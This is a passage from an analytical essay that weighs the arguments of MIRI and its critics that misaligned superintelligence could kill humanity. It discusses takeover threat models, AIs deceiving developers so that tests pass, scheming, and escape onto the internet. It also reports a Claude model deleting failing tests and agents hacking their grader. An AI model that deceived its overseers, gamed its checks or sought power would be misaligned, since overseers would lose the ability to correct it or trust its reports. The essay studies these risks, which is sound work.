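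### Why defeat would mean death

Conquerors have often let the conquered live, so the school needs a reason to expect worse from an AI. MIRI's researchers give three.

People depend on sunlight, air, water and food, all of which an AI could use for something else. Soares notes that living things are also fuel. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of them at about ten times what the same area gets from sunlight in a day. An indifferent AI could take both the forests and the Sun.

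People could also build a rival. Even if they were no threat themselves, they would have recently shown that they can make a superintelligence, and the next one might want something different. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first superintelligence to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

People could also die as a side effect. If an AI's machinery multiplied exponentially, its heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI compares people in this position to crabgrass on a building site.

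The argument about rivals applies best to an AI that has just won and is still vulnerable. A secure AI could guard people using few resources. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that even several superintelligent guards per person would add little to the resources needed to keep that person alive. The other two reasons apply however strong the AI is, but only if it is indifferent to people. Soares says his essay explains why an indifferent AI would kill everyone and does not try to show that an AI would be indifferent.

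### A little sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance faster argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky wrote his sunlight essay, which MIRI republished, to refute only this argument. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and people asking it to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

The cost of the gap is easy to work out. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth, with radius R, intercepts a disc of area πR²:

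share = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (6,400 km / 300 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss that amount, but Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't mean he will send it to someone.

An obvious reply is that people could pay for their sunlight. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours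 and Sylvania 45.

But this compares trading only with leaving Sylvania alone, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. The law also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the hay they ate, and their owners sent them to the glue factory. People could pay for their sunlight only if they could use it to make more of what the AI wanted than the AI could make with the same sunlight.

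A commenter on the essay objected that seizing something also has drawbacks. People fight back when something tries to take them apart, and an AI that attacked them would look untrustworthy to other AIs. Since the AI could get similar atoms elsewhere, even a small drawback might outweigh the benefit. This objection is good if several AIs of similar strength have to live with one another, but weak if a single AI can win without a fight.

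Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that if an AI ran off into the woods with a small solar panel, its makers would regard it as a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to serve it, because that would take the least effort.

The analogy does show that an AI wouldn't keep people alive just because doing so took few resources. It would also have to want them to survive, at least slightly. If it did, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies need only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Each body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts.

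Critics think the choice of Arnault undermines the analogy. One commenter estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, a share of his fortune over a million times the share the Earth would need. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, which doesn't help a stranger he has never heard of. But billions of strangers could ask Arnault for $77, while there is only one Earth to spare. People would also be asking to keep something they already have, which many would find harder to refuse than a request for a gift. Both points matter only if the AI shares some of that human reluctance, and the analogy can't settle whether it would.

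The most serious complaint is that Yudkowsky refuted a weak argument and left a much better one alone.

### Would it care a little?

Christiano had made the better argument in a long comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month, so it would lose very little of the universe. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and respecting gods they don't believe in.

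Keeping humans alive would take so few of an AI's resources that a very faint preference for it would be enough. An AI that gave human survival a billionth of its concern would be badly misaligned and might take everything else in the universe, but it could still leave people alive. Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 per cent. He worried less about an indifferent AI than about a war between AIs, in which a few days' advantage could be decisive, or a weak AI that had to kill people to win.

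The school's main reply concerns what the AI would care about rather than how much. The post *niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details that would be different in a very different mind. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved version rather than keep the originals, much as people who love wildlife might change animals to stop them from suffering, if they could. Christiano answered that people who try to help a creature usually stop if it objects. After the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit its tastes, which some people would consider worse than death.

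An AI might also spare people out of caution. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who would distrust an AI that had killed its makers. It also couldn't be sure its victory was real. A civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might run simulations to see which AIs behave kindly, and reward those that do. Soares finds most such ideas implausible. He accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but doubts that this is what anyone means by survival.

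Ryan Greenblatt estimated probabilities for these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He puts the chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would fail to save people from the AIs' industrial expansion at about 20 per cent. It might fail because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never act on so weak a motive. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to save people is therefore roughly 0.85 × 0.8, or 70 per cent.

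After allowing for stronger motives, for AIs that want people dead and for deaths during the takeover itself, Greenblatt arrives at a 25 per cent chance of extinction. If people avoid extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die on average:

expected share of people killed = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

A reader who accepted the general approach gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even a little, arguing that developers able to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. But preventing a takeover requires an AI to put people's wishes above nearly all its own ambitions, while sparing people may require only a billionth of that concern. Developers could therefore fail to prevent a takeover and still, by accident, create an AI that spares people. The AI would still have to care about actual people rather than some improved substitute,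 which Greenblatt's notes do not discuss in detail.

If Greenblatt is right, the title of the 2025 book is much harder to defend than the warning behind it. Suppose building a superintelligence leads to a takeover 95 per cent of the time. The chance of extinction is then about 24 per cent, but humanity still almost certainly loses control of its future. By Yudkowsky's test, that alignment has succeeded "if there are any survivors", most of those takeovers would be successes, although no developer would have intended them.

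Greenblatt and Christiano both consider a takeover unacceptable on either estimate. Soares says he has given the question little thought because he cares mainly about what becomes of the universe. One commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. The commenter added that telling people everyone will almost certainly die, if it is false, is like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill all of humanity.

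## Premise 6: there is only one try, so nobody should build it

Engineers learned to make safe boilers, bridges and aircraft largely by studying the ones that failed. The last premise is that nobody can learn to make a safe superintelligence this way, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to study it. Even if some people survived a takeover, they could not use what they learned to correct the machine.

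Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. His examples in the edited *AGI Ruin* that MIRI hosts include an AI that can design microscopic machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. Another is an AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Neither example involves a public release, so a company could reach the critical try during an internal test without knowing it.

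Yudkowsky also thinks humanity faces a deadline. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He thinks humanity would be in serious danger even if it had unlimited safe retries before a deadline, or unlimited time for a single try, and that it has neither.

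### Why tests on weaker AIs may not be enough

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn all sorts of things from AIs too weak to kill them. He doubts those lessons will still hold for stronger AIs.

A company has to train an AI in situations where mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where they aren't, because it can't let the AI kill its operators and then correct it. A bank manager who has watched a new clerk work honestly at the counter for a year has a milder version of this problem, since the manager still knows little about what the clerk would do alone with an open vault and a false passport.

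A stronger AI has options that a weaker one lacks, such as talking its operators into something, escaping onto the internet, or killing its programmers and taking their place. It may also think in new ways, so that a fault its developers had fixed comes back in another form.

Yudkowsky's main example of a late problem is deception, in which an AI behaves well on purpose to mislead its developers. If deception arrives about halfway through the sequence in which problems appear, half of all the problems will first appear after AIs have begun to hide things. From then on, a good test result means very little. Suppose developers think an AI is as likely to be deceptive as honest. An honest AI passes their test 95 per cent of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes, and a deceptive one always passes. If the AI passes, then

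P(deceptive, given a pass) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent

so the developers should be very slightly more suspicious than before.

Researchers could try to create the later problems early, in a laboratory, and solve them there. Yudkowsky thinks this would work only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the real system.

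Some people inside the companies also doubt that the good behaviour of current models is much evidence about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned. He would probably have chosen the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, but he was still very worried about future models.

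### Space probes and reactors

In the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but after the launch nobody can reach it to repair it. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported the effect of the thrusters in imperial units and another team's software expected metric units. The figures were wrong by a factor of about 4.5, and the mistake would have been trivial to correct before the launch.

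A commenter on the forum version of MIRI's *The Problem* used satellites to explain that people can test something in advance only when the differences between the test and the real thing don't matter. A crash test is good evidence about a car because the cars on sale are almost exact copies of the one that hit the wall. Engineers can put each part of a satellite in a vacuum chamber, but the chamber still has gravity, and the test may not reproduce the radiation of space or the effects of long use.

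Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss nuclear reactors, Chernobyl in particular. A reactor can run away faster than its operators can act, and the margin for error is small. The delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's chain reaction slow are only about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons uranium releases, so operators have time to react only while the multiplication factor k stays below about 1.0065. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the tips of the descending control rods at first sped up the reaction, and the power surged within seconds. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had already argued that an AI doing something powerful enough to save the world could not be safe merely by being weak. It would be more like a reactor core, which melts down unless its design keeps working.

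Some such projects have succeeded. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, and Viking 1 landed on Mars at NASA's first attempt. But the engineers knew the laws of motion, and NASA had rehearsed many of the steps on earlier flights. The school thinks alignment has nothing comparable to those laws. The nuclear industry also survived Chernobyl and could learn from it.

### Learning from smaller failures

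Christiano made the best-known objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error. He thought the lack of a second chance was a bigger problem for institutions than for the science, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds something dangerous. He also expected AI to help with alignment research well before any AI could overpower humanity, whereas Yudkowsky thinks an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to help.

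A defender of *The Problem* replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the critical try, and gave the example of a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, what people learn from the baby has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down.

One critic answered that the two situations are different but may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that the lessons from weaker AI will probably fail, the school has to say what about a more powerful AI would make them fail.

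The dragon's inventor then offered some numbers. Suppose 24 things change between the AIs that people can safely watch fail and the ones that can kill them. People notice early signs of 12 changes and foresee another 6, which leaves 6 surprises. If each surprise has an independent 30 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one kills everyone is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. If each has a 3 per cent chance, it is 17 per cent. The example gives a reason to worry, but how much to worry depends on how likely each surprise is to be fatal.

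The critic agreed that it would be foolish to keep giving an AI more power just because it had never rebelled when it couldn't win. But taking over the world may be much harder than scheming (pretending to be loyal while waiting for a chance to rebel). If so, AIs will start to scheme while they are still too weak to take over, and developers will have time to find methods that prevent scheming. The critic saw no reason for those methods to stop working just as an AI became able to take over.

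The school's defenders pointed to failures that developers knew about but had not fixed. In 2025 one of Anthropic's Claude models was deleting tests that its code failed instead of correcting the code. The critic thought that if developers found good remedies for such cheating, and the remedies kept working as models slowly improved, developers would probably survive another tenfold increase in effective computing power. Developers have not yet met that condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program that graded them.

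The incident also supports Christiano's view, since people did learn from it. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: the incident and the speed at which AI now helps to build its successors. He says every leading company should act as though the incident had happened to it.

A popular version of Christiano's objection is that people will have many opportunities to step in before a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, one of three common objections that it reconstructs and assesses. The odds look encouraging at first. If people have an even chance of catching a fault at each of five independent checkpoints, the probability that they miss it at all five is only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

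Real checkpoints would not be independent, though. An AI that concealed its aims might pass all five for that reason, and a company afraid of losing its lead might ignore all five warnings. The AI might also resist any attempt to correct it.

The time between checkpoints matters too. The critic of the dragon example thought that three years of work with roughly human-level AIs would make a takeover about a third as likely.

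Christiano now expects much less time. In November 2026, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that superintelligence had about a one in three chance of arriving within a year unless developers slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and doubted that companies and governments would notice things going wrong. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. The help from AI that he predicted in 2022 would have to come when people had the least time to check it.

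### The debate between Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving used to work at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A forum member published a written version of the debate in November (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

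Yudkowsky and Irving began with a quick survey of their disagreements. Yudkowsky suggested that they take turns stating beliefs the other might reject. The listener would hold a hand near the floor to show little disagreement and high in the air to show a lot. Yudkowsky went first and said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving held his hand high.

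A raised hand gives only a rough idea of someone's view. Yudkowsky's statement covered institutions as well as the technical problem, so Irving might have thought the problem easier, the institutions better, or both. But Irving was rejecting more than the claim that present companies will fail, because Yudkowsky had also ruled out success by institutions somewhat better than today's.

Irving does take the danger seriously. Some people hope that AIs trained on week-long tasks will not learn to carry out a takeover lasting years. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this is "a completely wrong argument" because it confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. An AI that has learned to correct its own mistakes over a week may be able to carry out a much longer plan one piece at a time.

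Resolution is trying to get round the critical try. Experiments on existing models can only study systems below superintelligence, so it also uses mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce problems that arise above human level. These might show, for instance, that one family of training methods fails where another works. The longest part of the debate was about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise work that people can't judge unaided. In one method, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

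If researchers can work out in advance what would go wrong, nobody has to run the fatal experiment to find out. MIRI had similar hopes for theory in 2013 but later gave up on finishing it in time. Unlike MIRI in 2013, Resolution has capable AIs to study and to help with the work, but it may have much less time.

### Three plans

Yudkowsky has supported three very different plans for a world in which the first superintelligence could decide everything.

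In the 2000s Yudkowsky wanted a careful team to build superintelligence first, because a friendly one could stop later ones from doing harm. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy recalls that he expected a small group to write a self-improving "seed AI", and that he dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. His ambition was more reasonable for a small non-profit then than it would be now, because a few gifted programmers might have won a race to write a seed AI but had no chance in one that required billions of dollars' worth of chips.

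By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking how the makers of the first powerful AI could prevent anyone else from destroying the world a few months later. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that building a harmless AI would not be enough, since a sponge is also very safe but doesn't stop anybody. The makers would need a "pivotal act" that does stop others, and his example is having the AI burn every GPU, the kind of chip that trains neural networks. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that he chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires because all the acts he thought would work were politically unmentionable.

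An AI able to destroy the world's GPUs could probably also kill everyone, so its makers would have to align it on the first critical try. Yudkowsky saw no way around this because he thought no act was weak enough to be safe, strong enough to stop every rival, and still beyond what people could do without AI.

In his 2022 reply, Christiano rejected the search for a single decisive act. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in many ordinary ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow. There is also a political objection, since destroying other countries' computers without their consent would be an act of war.

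In March 2023 Yudkowsky published a third plan in *Time*. An open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite halt to large training runs everywhere, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down large clusters of GPUs, track all sales of the chips, and limit the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

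Less than a year before his *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people can't just decide not to build AGI. Even if all the powerful actors held back, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In *Time* he asked for something close to such a stop.

MIRI made the plan its objective in 2024. According to its communications strategy, it feared that ordinary politics would reduce any law to a useless compromise, so it decided to tell policymakers bluntly that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. The manager replied that many other organisations were already doing that, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.

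MIRI also made the smaller request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules, monitoring and procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

One critical commenter put the chance of extinction this century below 20 per cent if AI development is not paused, and thought MIRI's arguments too informal to justify closing down a field that would probably benefit people now alive. The campaign has attracted some attention. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien list Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among those who praised the 2025 book, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

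### The draft agreement

MIRI's governance team published a detailed proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped dangerous advances while letting people go on using existing AI. The draft measures training runs in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. These are its main terms:

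- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- The members track AI chips and check how their owners use them, because they can't rely on trust.

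The limits on chips and on training fit together. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so with 16 of them

time to reach the limit = 10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit, while 10,000 chips would reach it in just over a day. The limit is also low, since outside estimates put GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about 20 times the limit.

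The ban on research is the most intrusive term, but limits on computing power would soon become ineffective without it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 81 times as much. MIRI's team thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once. They also said advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

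### What else a halt requires

Someone could accept all six premises and still oppose this treaty, because the case for a halt also assumes that countries can enforce it, that people would use the time well, and that nothing milder would be enough.

Enforcement is easier because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town. But algorithms are easy to copy, and a country that cheated might expect to gain a great deal. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the politics in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, a critic of the school. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed less than he had expected, though Kokotajlo gave AI more than a 50 per cent chance of surpassing all human experts before 2029 and Erdil gave it about 20 per cent. One conclusion was that the United States should stop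 antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. One argument against pausing immediately was that "people still won't understand what's at stake".

Christiano's proposal is narrower. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, and the company that built it could no longer slow down even if it saw the AI going wrong.

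Whether waiting would help depends on what people can learn in the meantime. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly. He compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could study existing models but could not train stronger ones. The school puts its hopes in better theory, or in biotechnology that makes researchers more intelligent. *The Problem* calls for a halt at least until scientists agree that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, which might take decades.

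A long halt would also have victims if AI could have saved them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.8 billion in 30 years. Suppose that AI would have prevented half of those deaths, and count only the eight billion people alive today. A 30-year halt then saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

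0.9 billion / 8 billion ≈ 11 percentage points

A halt that worked would easily pass this test at Soares's odds but fail it at Carlsmith's original 5 per cent. However, anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in risk.

Scott Alexander's 2025 review of the book describes a moderate camp that wants more responsible companies, better regulation and more safety research. He says MIRI thinks these measures are like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. MIRI's leaders also don't expect a warning clear enough to justify waiting for it. Alexander adds that each camp believes its own tone will persuade more people.

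The disagreement follows largely from the two camps' estimates of the risk. Suppose moderate measures would halve the odds of disaster. For someone who starts at 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, the risk falls only to about 90 per cent, so the measures look nearly useless. For someone who starts at 25 per cent, or 1 to 3, it falls to about 14 per cent, and the same measures look well worth having.

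The defender who invented the dragon similarly conceded that if companies could solve alignment given a few more years of testing, there might be a less drastic way to get those years than a worldwide shutdown. The defender thought this made no practical difference, because Anthropic would fail with or without two extra years. The argument for a halt instead of a delay therefore depends on a very pessimistic view of premise 3.

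### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei hopes to gain that kind of time. In September 2026 he proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to align them and let the evaluators confirm that they are aligned.

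In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

He still considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are very large, and that people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make.

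Amodei therefore disagrees with the school about whether a halt is possible and whether anything less would be enough. He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what people could achieve in a year or two. His plan would give developers longer to prepare and let outsiders judge whether they were ready. There would still be a critical try, since somebody would eventually run the first AI able to take over.

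Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's outlook the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He is frustrated that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Whether that is true is the main point in dispute. Pacing could greatly reduce the risk if alignment mostly requires care and time. But if developers lack a basic idea, a slower schedule helps only if somebody finds it.

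Other critics doubt that Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. Embedded evaluators and a binding law would partly meet this objection, though so far Anthropic has chosen the length of its own delay.

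## How other accounts of AI killing humanity differ

Many people who fear that AI could kill everyone disagree with Yudkowsky about how it would happen. In his account, a misaligned superintelligence kills people suddenly and without useful warning, the argument for expecting this needs all six premises, and the only remedy he trusts is to stop anyone from building it. Other accounts differ in who or what does the killing, the number of AIs, the speed, the amount of warning or the premises. These differences affect what people could do about the danger. A treaty against superintelligence would not stop a terrorist who can do enough harm with a weaker AI, and making an AI always do what its owner wants would not help if the owner wanted to be a dictator.

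### Failure spread over many systems

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that people usually picture a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity. He thought failure would probably look different, and described a slow version and a sudden one.

In the slow version, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A machine can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because anyone can count votes, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report them all. A policing system could prevent 100 of them or make reporting so tiresome that residents report only 400. If the city judges the system by reported burglaries, discouraging reports looks far better than preventing burglaries.

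People can correct one bad measure, but Christiano feared that after years of pursuing bad measures in business, policing and law-making, society would be too complicated for people to correct. Many people would be getting richer, so they might never all agree that things had gone wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. He called this "going out with a whimper". People would lose their influence over the future, but they would not necessarily die.

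In the sudden version, "going out with a bang", some AIs come to seek influence. Training could favour them by accident, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, and promoting AIs that seem nice favours those that are good at seeming so. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They would be useful and look harmless while people could still replace them. Then a war or a cyberattack might make many automated systems fail at once, and the influence-seekers would gain more by controlling the aftermath than by cooperating.

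Like the school's argument, this version assumes that AIs have wrong goals and seek power, but it doesn't require a single superintelligence or a master plan. There might be warnings, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. But if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting. Reversing the shift to AI would also be difficult. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AIs. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from reversing the change.

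Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will run much of the economy before one of them can kill everyone. Christiano partly allowed for this when he wrote that, with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would occur inside one AI laboratory and his expectations would look more like the usual picture. He now thinks takeoff could be very close. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, in which case "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The two still disagree about how likely death is, but they disagree less about how suddenly people could lose control.

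### Five answers to "But how?"

Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. Critch is an AI safety researcher, and Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they now lead the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded on the view that nobody can yet define safety rigorously for a powerful AI, even in theory.

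They sort every event that kills all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and tell a story for each class:

- **Nobody.** Robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs and political offices. Solar panels and other machinery for the robots replace farmland, and most people starve.
- **States.** Countries give huge drone fleets fixed rules for when to strike back. Each violation sets off a larger response, until a world war kills nearly everyone.
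- **Institutions.** Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a deadly disease and tries to bargain with a vaccine that only it has, but the bargaining fails.
- **Individuals.** People who want humanity dead rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw.
- **AI itself.** An AI that runs a social media service wants to survive, so it bribes an employee of another company for a copy of a more general AI. Together they seize the internet and win a war with the help of human allies. Once their economy no longer needs people, they use the survivors as raw material.

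A case counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims, as in the war between states. Every case fits at least one class, and a case that fits several goes into the first of them.

Yudkowsky's account doesn't fit neatly into one class. A superintelligence that kills people to stop them from building a rival intends their deaths, but one whose waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable may not. A critic who argues that machines can't want anyone dead therefore answers only part of the school's case and only one of the five classes.

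The taxonomy contains no probabilities, however, and a vivid story is not evidence that an event is likely. The school can also object that in the stories about states, companies and terrorists, AIs able to replace whole armies still obey people. If premise 3 is true, AIs that capable might take control before human conflicts killed everyone. MIRI's halt would also remove much of the technology that these stories depend on. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no remedy, because any remedy would require someone to have the power to prevent such events, and they did not want to say who.

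### When nobody needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain in detail how people could lose everything without any human or machine planning it. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the US, workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of output, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

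If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, these reasons to look after people become weaker. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Solving the problem in one place can make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. AI might also produce much of the culture that shapes how people vote.

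In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford to live. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year growing wheat and would earn $10,000 under solar panels that power a data centre. People who want bread would have to pay enough to make wheat as profitable as the panels, and they may have no wages. Kulveit's team thinks the process could plausibly end in extinction.

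The argument is much stronger for loss of influence than for death. Feeding everyone would take a tiny share of such a rich economy, so people would starve only if nobody with power was willing to spend even that. The team would reply that human institutions have done terrible things even while they needed people, and that AI could remove the limit this need has always set.

The school expects a superintelligence to act before such a slow process finishes. Mowshowitz, who is close to the school, thinks the two dangers are fairly similar. He writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that a large population of AIs more capable than any human "probably effectively takes over even if it doesn't try", since it would soon control a growing share of the world's resources.

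Kulveit's team recommends measuring how much control AI has over the economy and decision-making, limiting its influence, strengthening human control, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with people's interests. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### A collapse made of smaller crises

Society could also break down before it reached a thriving economy without people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls accounts like Yudkowsky's "decisive", because in them one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 100, and ten crises each leave it 10 per cent weaker. It can then withstand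 a shock of only about 35 (100 × 0.9¹⁰), so a shock of 40 destroys it.

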